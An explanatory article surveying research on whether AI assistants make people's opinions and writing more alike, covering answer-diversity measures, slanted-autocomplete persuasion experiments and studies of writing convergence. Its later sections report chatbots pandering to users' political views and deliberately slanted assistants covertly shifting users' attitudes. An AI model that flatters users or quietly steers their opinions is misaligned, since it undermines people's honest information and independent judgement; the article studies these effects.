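# Do shared AI assistants make people think and write alike?

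## What is the worry, and do AI assistants give everyone the same answers?

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are programs that answer questions and draft text in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Suppose a million people ask the same assistant whether sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote. They may all read much the same answer, whereas friends, teachers, newspapers and search engines might have given them different arguments. Some researchers fear that, over enough questions, this will make people's opinions and writing more alike.

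AI assistants certainly have enough users for any such effect to be widespread. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it has 1.2 billion weekly users in all. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at just over 700 million in July 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini, so adding these figures together would count some people twice.

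### Four claims

The worry joins four claims:

1. Assistants give different people similar answers.
2. People take on what the answers contain, as opinions or as wording.
3. The variety of what people write or believe then falls across the population. This fall is called homogenization.
4. The group is worse off for it.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A million people can read the same answer about whether 16-year-olds should vote and ignore it. They can also accept it without their views becoming more alike, because a group's average view can change (an opinion shift) without a change in its spread, which is how far its members' views differ from one another.

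Suppose five people rate their support for letting sixteen-year-olds vote as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. The average is 4 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.41. If an assistant moves everyone up one point, the average rises to 5 and the standard deviation stays at 1.41. If it instead moves everyone halfway towards 4, the average stays at 4 and the standard deviation halves to 0.71. Only the second case is homogenization, and an experimenter who reports only averages will miss it. Homogenization can also be harmless or even beneficial. When people give up a false belief about a medicine, for example, their views become more alike and they are better off.

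### The crop analogy

The usual word for the danger, "monoculture", comes from farming. A farmer who sows a single high-yielding variety does well until a disease arrives that the variety cannot resist, and then the whole field fails. In 1970 a fungus destroyed around 15% of the United States maize crop because most of the hybrids planted that year shared the same genetic weakness.

Computer security specialists borrowed the term "monoculture" in the early 2000s. Daniel Geer and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that because nearly all desktop computers ran Microsoft's software, one malicious program could disable most of the world's computers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan later applied the term to algorithms, in a 2021 model of "algorithmic monoculture" in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. An epistemic monoculture would be a state in which most people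 form their beliefs using the same source or method, so they make the same errors and omissions.

Andrew Peterson's term "knowledge collapse" means a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people, according to the definition quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026). The analogy with crops holds only to the extent that people, like plants, have no other sources to consult.

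### How varied are the facts?

The largest test of whether assistants give similar answers looked at statements of fact. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. The models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers phrased the request for each topic in the same 200 ways, such as "write me an essay about ...", and collected 1.7 million answers.

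To count the claims in the answers, the researchers had another model split each answer into single claims, three sentences at a time, which produced about 70 million claims. A second program grouped claims with the same meaning, which required that each follow from the other. For example, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" belong in one group, but "The Berlin Wall fell" does not, because it doesn't imply the year. In a check on samples, about 14% of claims that belonged in a group were missing from it.

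Wright and colleagues then borrowed a measure that ecologists use to count species:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all claims that fall in group $i$, and $D$ is the effective number of different claims. Ten equally common claims give $D = 10$. If one of the ten makes up 91% of the total and the others 1% each, $D$ drops to about 1.65, although all ten still appear. The researchers also trimmed the samples to equal completeness, because it takes a larger sample to capture the full range of a varied source.

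For comparison, they ran the first 40 Google results on each topic through the same procedure. The web pages averaged 3,110 and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, so the search results were 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release on the study, reverses the comparison and reports GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied, but the correct figure in that direction is about 16%. The true gap is probably larger, since the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' answers.

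Most models scored far below GPT-5, averaging about 940 when they answered from memory. Giving them extracts from web pages along with the question added roughly 660, though the gain was bigger for countries about which the search had found varied pages. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, but newer models were generally more varied than their predecessors in every family except Qwen. That trend does not fit the expectation that knowledge collapse is already under way.

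The comparison measures what a whole population could come across. That is the right quantity for studying knowledge collapse, but it doesn't describe what any one reader sees, because few people read forty web pages on a topic and nobody sends 200 versions of one request.

### Do rival companies' models answer alike?

If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave clearly different answers, a population split among them would keep some variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. A program turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar matters. Comparing two embeddings gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts. Different models' answers to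 the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o shared whole phrases when asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases.

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret because two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took pairs from Jiang and colleagues' data that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of those pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among answers that a single model gave to a single request, Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8, even with a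 setting meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

It is also undisputed that the models' answers cluster around one idea. In the original data, 90% of their metaphors for time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and there is no human figure to compare with the 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, and dropped the attempt.

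In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Their main statistics use only seven of the models, one per company, so that closely related models would not distort the result. The table gives the average distance between two respondents' answers; higher means more different.

| Test | Task | Seven models | 102 people |
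|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | List creative uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | Write a chain of words, each prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | List ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but their answers were more alike than people's were. On the Alternative Uses test, five of Meta's Llama models differed from one another almost as much as models from unrelated companies did (0.441 against 0.445), so switching supplier added almost no variety. Telling the models to be bold and novel raised the distance between their answers to 0.576, still well below the human figure. However, these models date from 2024, and results from lists of words may not apply to political views.

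Opinion essays are closer to the worry. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 short essays by invited writers, from 195 debates on the *New York Times* website, with essays that models from five companies wrote on the same questions. Another model judged which essays made substantially the same main argument. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but no longer trying to be sterile, a position that two of the nine human writers took.

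Part of that gap comes from the study's design. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which discards the rarer points the model made. Newspaper editors also presumably invite contributors because they will disagree, and a random set of readers would have repeated one another more. When the researchers asked each model for a varied set of essays, the unique share rose to between 45% and 82%. Even then, a typical model produced only about half of the arguments the human writers had made, and the models were most likely to miss arguments that only one writer had raised.

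It is unclear whether rival models are becoming more alike. Patel and colleagues tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternative Uses test, the distance between different companies' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On everyday requests, it fell only slightly, from 0.34 to just above 0.32. This need not contradict Wright and colleagues, who counted how many claims one model makes across many phrasings. Each model could make a wider range of claims even if that range is the same for all of them.

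Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between the models they tested fell by 10% when they compared whole answers by embedding, but rose by 9.6% when they matched answers sentence by sentence. The sentence-level measure agreed better with human judgements of shared meaning. They also found that each model now repeats itself more on most of their 25 measures. This is hard to reconcile with Wright and colleagues' trend, and the different prompts, measures and years may or may not explain it.

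### Why training narrows the answers

Some of the similarity between different companies' assistants probably comes from the text they are trained on. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping collections of web pages, such as the public archive Common Crawl. A model trained only to predict such text is called a base model. It might continue the question about votes at sixteen with a rant, a campaign leaflet or a list of further exam questions, since all of these exist online.

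Companies therefore train it further. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The result is a feedback-tuned model. In the usual mathematical description, it gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability, $r$ is a score learned from the human judgements, and $\beta$ sets how firmly the training holds the model to its starting point. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour familiar text. Suppose the score simply rises with familiarity, $r = \alpha \ln \pi_0$. The formula then becomes $\pi \propto \pi_0^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$, and common answers gain at the expense of rare ones. With $\alpha = \beta$, three equally good answers that the base model gave 60%, 30% and 10% of the time end up at about 78%, 20%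 and 2%. No rater thought the third answer was wrong. It was merely unusual. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the outcome with a request for a joke about coffee, to which Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all gave the same one.

Human raters are not the only cause, and may not be the main one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. Its two main finished versions kept 34% and 38% of the base model's variety in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% in the first stage, when it learned to imitate answers written by two other models, before any training on preferences. The other version lost 38% through imitation and a further 23% through preference training. Imitation might also help explain why rival companies' models resemble each other,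 if several of them learn from the same few models; Jiang and colleagues list machine-written training text among the possible reasons.

Losing some of this variety did no harm, because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, just 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems, though 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Peter and colleagues argue more generally that further training should make answers more accurate and less abusive, which will narrow their range.

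### From similar answers to similar people

In these experiments, researchers sent models identical or nearly identical requests and compared the answers. None of the experiments had a person using an assistant, and real users ask for different things. A teacher who writes "I oppose votes at sixteen, find the holes in my case" wants something other than the four standard paragraphs. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, telling models to write as a poet with a taste for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

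Users may not ask an assistant for alternatives. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish the answers a model gives by default from those a user can get by asking for others. Ten requests for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers produced only Euclid's, though at least 200 are known. In their tests, asking for alternatives added some variety but left a substantial gap.

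A single answer can also contain a range of views, even if everyone receives the same one. Suppose a million people get an identical answer that sets out five positions on whether sixteen-year-olds should vote. Any measure that compares answers with one another, such as the embedding scores above, would rate those answers as perfectly uniform. Yet many of the readers might have met only one or two of the positions in their usual newspaper. They could finish with more arguments to choose from and opinions as far apart as before, or they could all settle on whichever position the answer put first. Comparing the models' texts cannot show which of these happens.

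## Do AI assistants change what their users think?

People who choose to use an AI assistant may already think differently from those who don't, so researchers have to assign the assistant at random to find out whether it changes users' views. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,506 people in the United States. Each participant wrote at least five sentences on a mock discussion page, replying to a post that asked whether social media is good for society. Of the participants, 507 wrote unaided, 508 used an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 used one that criticised it.

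The assistant worked like the predictive text in an email program. About 1.5 seconds after a participant stopped typing, a suggested continuation appeared in grey, letter by letter. Participants could press tab to accept it one word at a time, ask for a different suggestion, or ignore it.

The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. To make its suggestions favor one side, the researchers gave it a hidden instruction to explain why social media is either good or bad for society. At first this failed with people who argued firmly for the other side, because the model continued their argument. So the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

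Another 500 people judged the sentences in the finished posts. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The favourable assistant multiplied the odds that a sentence argued for social media by 2.04, and the critical one multiplied the odds that a sentence argued against it by 2.0. Participants typed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole, so they had not just accepted whatever appeared. Haste explains some of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), posts that took under 160 seconds differed from unaided ones by 0.38, and posts that took four to six minutes differed by 0.20.

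People can write things they do not believe, so the survey after the task is the better test of opinion. In that survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The effect size $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. With an effect of 0.22, the average assisted participant ranks above about 59% of the unaided group, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

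Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% disagreed that the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" when the suggestions supported their own view, compared with 30% when the suggestions opposed it.

### How could autocomplete change an opinion?

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence latent persuasion. The assistant made one side of the question easier to write, whereas in ordinary persuasion someone composes a message to convince an audience. A company could build such a slant into its assistant by accident, and it would then reach every user.

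The researchers consider three ways the assistant might have influenced people. Its suggestions may have given them information or arguments they had not thought of. But the effect of new arguments should build up over a post, and the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. People may instead have deferred to the assistant as they would to a knowledgeable person. Most did credit it with expertise, even when it disagreed with them, but their comments showed no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

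The third possibility is that writing itself changed their minds. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly by observing their own behavior. Someone who has written three sentences in praise of social media may conclude that they like it. Jakesch and colleagues find support for this in the fact that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many of its suggestions. That evidence is weak, because people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its text.

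The experiment has other limits. It covered one topic, chosen partly because few people hold entrenched views on it, and the assistant was deliberately slanted, much more strongly than most commercial assistants would be. Participants took the survey in the same session as the task, and the researchers think the change in opinion was probably temporary. They asked participants about their earlier opinions only after the task, and the assistant had slightly shifted even those recollections. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but nobody can tell which participants' opinions changed, or by how much.

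### A larger test, with warnings

Four of the five researchers took part in a follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which dealt with several of these limits. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, written for the psychology news site PsyPost.

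In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without help. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with the unaided group. The list had a weaker effect, which suggests the arguments alone do not account for the change. Timing and repetition may also matter, since people saw the list once, before writing, but saw suggestions throughout.

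Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Self-perception could still explain this shift, even though these participants typed every word themselves, because a suggestion can influence what someone writes in their own words. They were also a self-selected group, so comparing them with all the unaided writers is less reliable than comparing the groups the researchers assigned.

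For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested an argument that the death penalty breaches the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards the side its suggestions favoured, while the opinions of those who wrote without it did not change.

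The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but both groups' views shifted as much as those of participants who received no warning. About three-quarters of the assisted participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The new experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. In the second experiment, weeks passed between the first survey and the writing, but the researchers measured only short-term change after the writing. The effect could fade within a day, or it could equally well grow with daily use.

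### Does a shared shift make people more alike?

Mor Naaman, an author of both studies, told Science News that AI can homogenize thoughts as well as words. An average shift does not establish that by itself. Suppose a person holds view $x$ on a five-point scale, the assistant's position is $a$, and the person moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards it. The new view is

$$x' = (1-w)\,x + w\,a$$

If everyone uses the same assistant, $wa$ adds the same amount to every view, so it doesn't change the spread. The factor $1-w$ shrinks the gap between any two people's views, and therefore the standard deviation. The table compares this case with three others. In the last two rows, half the people start at 2 and half at 4, and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards their own assistant.

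| What happens | Average view | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by 0.2 | 3 → 3.2 | 1 → 1 |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to an assistant at 4 | 3 → 3.2 | 1 → 0.8 |
| The camp at 2 uses an assistant at 2.5, the camp at 4 one at 3.5 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 0.9 |
| The camp at 2 uses an assistant at 1, the camp at 4 one at 5 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1.2 |

The first two rows end with the same average, but they differ for people whose view is already stronger than the assistant's. Someone who starts at 4.5 rises to 4.7 in the first row and falls to 4.4 in the second. Researchers can check which happens by measuring each person before and after, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in their second experiment.

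The published percentages from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment allow a rough calculation of how widely opinions were spread, with the three survey answers scored as −1, 0 and 1. The unaided group has a standard deviation of about 0.82. In one assisted group, 45% answered that social media is good, and an effect of 0.22 implies that about 25% answered that it is not, which gives a standard deviation of 0.81. The average moved but the spread hardly changed, although a question with only three answers would hide small movements. The two assisted groups moved in opposite directions, so people in a country divided between those two assistants would disagree slightly more than before.

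The effect on the spread of opinion therefore depends on whether the answers people receive differ more or less than their opinions already do. The experiments could not measure this, because the researchers chose how the answers were slanted.

### Do real assistants moderate their users or pander to them?

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch tried to estimate the effect of real assistants. He started from tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and society, which, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Every chatbot he tested drew people away from extreme positions, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, pulled them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left.

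Users' views can become less diverse even when their assistants lean in different directions. In the third row of the table, each camp uses an assistant that leans toward its side, but the spread of views still falls because the assistants are closer together than the camps.

However, Burn-Murdoch's analysis used simulated users. According to James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), language models played the users, half of them with instructions about what to believe, and discussed politics with the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the original view plus 20% of the chatbot's answer, which is the equation above with $w = 0.2$. He measured the positions of the chatbots' answers but assumed how much those answers shift users' opinions. Rosen-Birch adds that the persuasion study Burn-Murdoch cites for the 20% tested chatbots instructed to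 persuade, and does not support applying that figure to every conversation.

Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. This is unfair, since Burn-Murdoch reports that the moderating pull remained when the chatbots had information about a user's politics. But sycophancy could still be stronger than his test suggested.

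In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots shift towards a user's political views. They had DeepSeek play five characters, from a far-left activist to a far-right populist, in three tones. Each character debated immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok, trying to win the chatbot over without stating its own ideology. The character ended the conversation when it judged that it had succeeded or had no hope of succeeding. The chatbots ended up agreeing with the character's opening view in 60–90% of conversations, and they recommended different news sources to different characters. Bisbee and colleagues conclude that chatbots may fragment public opinion by giving each side its own version of events.

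How much the chatbots adapted depended on the question. After the debates, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain no for about 60–70% of the far-right characters and for over 85% of the centrist and liberal ones. For practically every character, it rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, and its explanation of global warming did not vary with the character's politics.

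The headline rate of agreement is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, and Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates "a ceiling rather than a floor". The language model that was told to win the argument also judged whether it had won, and it expressed political views more clearly and persistently than most people do.

They also counted partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", in 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. On a scale from −1 (all liberal terms) to 1 (all conservative terms), a one-point higher score for the user was associated with a 0.32-point higher score for ChatGPT. This shows that some adaptation occurs outside the laboratory, though a chatbot can repeat a user's term without endorsing the user's opinion.

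Moderation and pandering can both occur at once. Suppose an assistant gives a user with view $x$ the answer $c + s(x - c)$, where $c$ is its answer to a centrist and $s$ measures how far it follows the user. At $s = 0$ everyone receives the same answer, and at $s = 1$ everyone hears their own opinion back. Putting this answer into the earlier equation changes the spread by the factor

$$1 - w(1 - s)$$

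With $w = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the spread falls to 0.9 of its original size instead of 0.8, so pandering halves the narrowing. An assistant that fully matched each user's views ($s = 1$) would leave the spread unchanged, and only one that went further than its users ($s > 1$) would widen it. Agreement could still do harm that the equation leaves out, such as making people surer of views they already hold.

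Neither Burn-Murdoch nor Bisbee and colleagues measured the attitudes of real users, so neither shows that people become more moderate or more polarised. Agência FAPESP describes an audit by Brazilian researchers in which all 21 models altered their answers to some degree to suit the user's politics, but the researchers examined only the answers, not their effect on users. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a study of real people, in which brief conversations with AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. If supporters of both candidates move that way, the gap between them narrows. But the chatbots in that study were trying to persuade people, so the result may not apply to assistants that wait for questions.

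### What if people would otherwise have searched the web?

Most of these studies compare using an assistant with using no source at all, but people who don't ask ChatGPT about immigration may search Google instead. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, compared chatbots with internet search in Britain. Their survey suggested that as many as 13% of eligible voters there had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election.

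Their trials involved 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy) with either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral in their ordinary form. Before and after the research, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with eight true and eight false statements.

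Doing research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones, and chatbots did this about as well as web search. The changes were small, at 0.2 of a point or less. On the scale of the statistical model, the estimated difference between the two methods was 0.02, compared with a gain of 0.26 from doing research. The 95% interval for that difference, −0.09 to 0.13, extends beyond the range of ±0.05 that the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as negligible, so either method could still have a modest advantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also cites research on retention suggesting that people may learn less deeply from AI summaries than from web searches.

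Here users moved towards the truth, and if the people who began with false beliefs moved furthest, their beliefs also became more alike.

Participants also agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones after researching a topic, and the shift was nearly the same size whether they had used a chatbot or a search engine. An opinion shift after using an assistant may therefore come more from reading about the subject than from the assistant. Luettgau and colleagues also found no difference between the methods in what they call extremism change, but they counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so they would have missed someone who went from mild to strong support.

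In separate trials with another 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed the average result, but this doesn't rule out an effect on individual beliefs. If the chatbot strengthened every user's existing belief, believers would move up the scale and doubters down it, so the average could stay the same while the spread grew.

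## Does AI assistance make people's writing and ideas more alike?

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared essays written with and without AI help. Such a comparison can show whether people's writing is converging, which opinion surveys can't, because two people who agree may still argue in quite different ways. The researchers hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with a base model (OpenAI's GPT-3) and one with a feedback-tuned model (InstructGPT), in random order and on different topics.

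Pressing tab brought up five possible continuations. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted about 70%, and the models supplied roughly a third of the text.

To compare arguments, the researchers had another model summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points. They then scored each essay $d$ by its average similarity to the other essays on its topic:

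$$\text{hom}(d) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{d' \neq d} \text{sim}(d, d')$$

Here $n = 10$ is the number of essays one group wrote on the topic. The similarity of two lists depends on how many words they share in the same order, and ranges from 0 to 1.

| How people wrote | Average similarity | Unique key points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.1536 | 94.1% |
| With the base model | 0.1578 | 92.7% |
| With the feedback-tuned model | 0.1660 | 87.7% |

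Only the feedback-tuned model made a statistically significant difference. The figures in the last column depend on how close two points must be to count as the same. Across the four settings the researchers tried, the figure was 3 to 6 percentage points lower when people wrote with the tuned model than when they wrote alone.

The effect is small. Similarity rose by about 8% from a low starting point, and most key points remained unique. But in the setting shown in the table, the share of key points that were not unique doubled, from about 6% to 12%.

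The platform recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' words from the model's. The extra repetition came from the model's text. The phrases writers typed themselves were as varied as in the essays they wrote alone. The evidence about their arguments is weaker, because the researchers could compare the writers' own key points only between the two assisted groups. Those points were equally varied in both groups.

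Both models are long out of date. They suggested ways to continue a sentence, whereas people now usually ask a chatbot for a draft or a rewrite.

### When the model drafts or edits the essay

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they pleased. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly. They had it write less than 40% of their text, and many used it only for information or advice. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

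Another model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 34 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would be.

The 68.9% increase can't be read as the effect of the chatbot, because access was assigned at random but people chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people with access to all 45 without would avoid this problem. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the unaided group, that comparison would show an increase of about 34%, which a trial this small could easily fail to detect.

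Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey what they really thought. That may be right, but confirming it would require a separate measure of their views, and the questionnaires the researchers describe covered language models, creativity and voice. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone were with theirs.

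The light users' essays varied about as much as those written without AI, so asking a chatbot for facts or criticism may do little to make essays alike. However, the light users chose for themselves how to use it.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second test. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had each drafted an essay on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students made small revisions that went in many directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told only to correct the grammar.

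One student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently enough to benefit from them.

However, essays that all shift by the same amount in the same direction stay as far apart as before, so a shared direction doesn't show that they converged. The embeddings that Abdulhai and colleagues used to measure meaning also reflect style. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% in general revisions, so some of the apparent change in meaning may be a more formal tone.

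### Similar wording or similar ideas?

An AI assistant could make people's wording more alike, their ideas more alike, or both. A single similarity score often mixes the two, although people can make the same argument in different words or use the same stock phrases to make opposite arguments.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) looks mainly at style. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. About 778,000 of these are Reddit stories, local news articles from the American site Patch and abstracts of computer science papers, posted between 2018 and 2024. The researchers scored each text for "writing complexity", an average of five features including the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much the scores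 varied each month.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance trended downwards in all three collections. Among the abstracts, it had already been falling and then fell faster. On Reddit and among the abstracts, the variance tended to fall after months in which a detector attributed more text to AI. The researchers found no such link in the local news, where the variance had dropped abruptly at ChatGPT's launch. Local reporters had barely had time to try the tool by then, so it is doubtful that ChatGPT caused that drop.

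The study's best-known figure, a 21–50% reduction in variance, comes not from this online writing but from an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 2,000 Reddit stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT. It therefore estimates what would happen if everyone had a model rewrite everything. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation fell by about 11–29%. There were exceptions. For example, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, though that rise could be due to chance.

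The rewrites mostly kept the original content. In 87% of cases, the rewritten text's embedding had a similarity above 0.95 to the original's. This may be compatible with Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, because an essay with one altered conclusion still shares nearly all of its subject matter with the draft. A rewriting test is also weak evidence about ideas in general, since the human author has already supplied them.

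Wording and ideas are easier to separate in computer code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, where entrants compete to make the best predictions from the same data.

He begins with a choice that hardly anyone thinks about. Programs often use random numbers, for instance to shuffle data. A programmer who wants the same result each time sets a "seed", a number that fixes the random sequence. Almost any number will do, and many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42. By May 2026 the figure was 91.9%. On Burtch's estimates the share grew by 0.31 percentage points a month before the release and by about 1.23 afterwards. (His text gives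 0.92, which is the increase in the rate.)

Burtch then measured the similarity of whole programs in two ways, after hiding the seeds and removing the comments:

- For wording, he counted the terms and pairs of terms in each program, giving more weight to rarer ones. Two programs that use the same variable names score as similar even if they solve the problem differently.
- For approach, he used embeddings from a model that its developers had trained to find code that does a given job. Two programs that use the same method score as similar even if their variable names differ.

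He tested both measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, and each measure detected what it was supposed to.

The average distance in wording between entries to the same contest started at about 0.78 and fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, a total of roughly 9% by mid-2026. Burtch found no significant change in approach, but his 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.0021 a month to a rise of 0.0006, so on this measure alone approaches could have been converging as fast as wording. Stronger support for his finding comes from contestants who had entered before ChatGPT, whose entries also converged in wording (a change of 0.032) but hardly at all in approach (0.002).

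Approach was somewhat affected, though. In contests where the share of code that appeared to come from AI was ten percentage points higher, entries were more similar by 0.017 in wording and 0.009 in approach.

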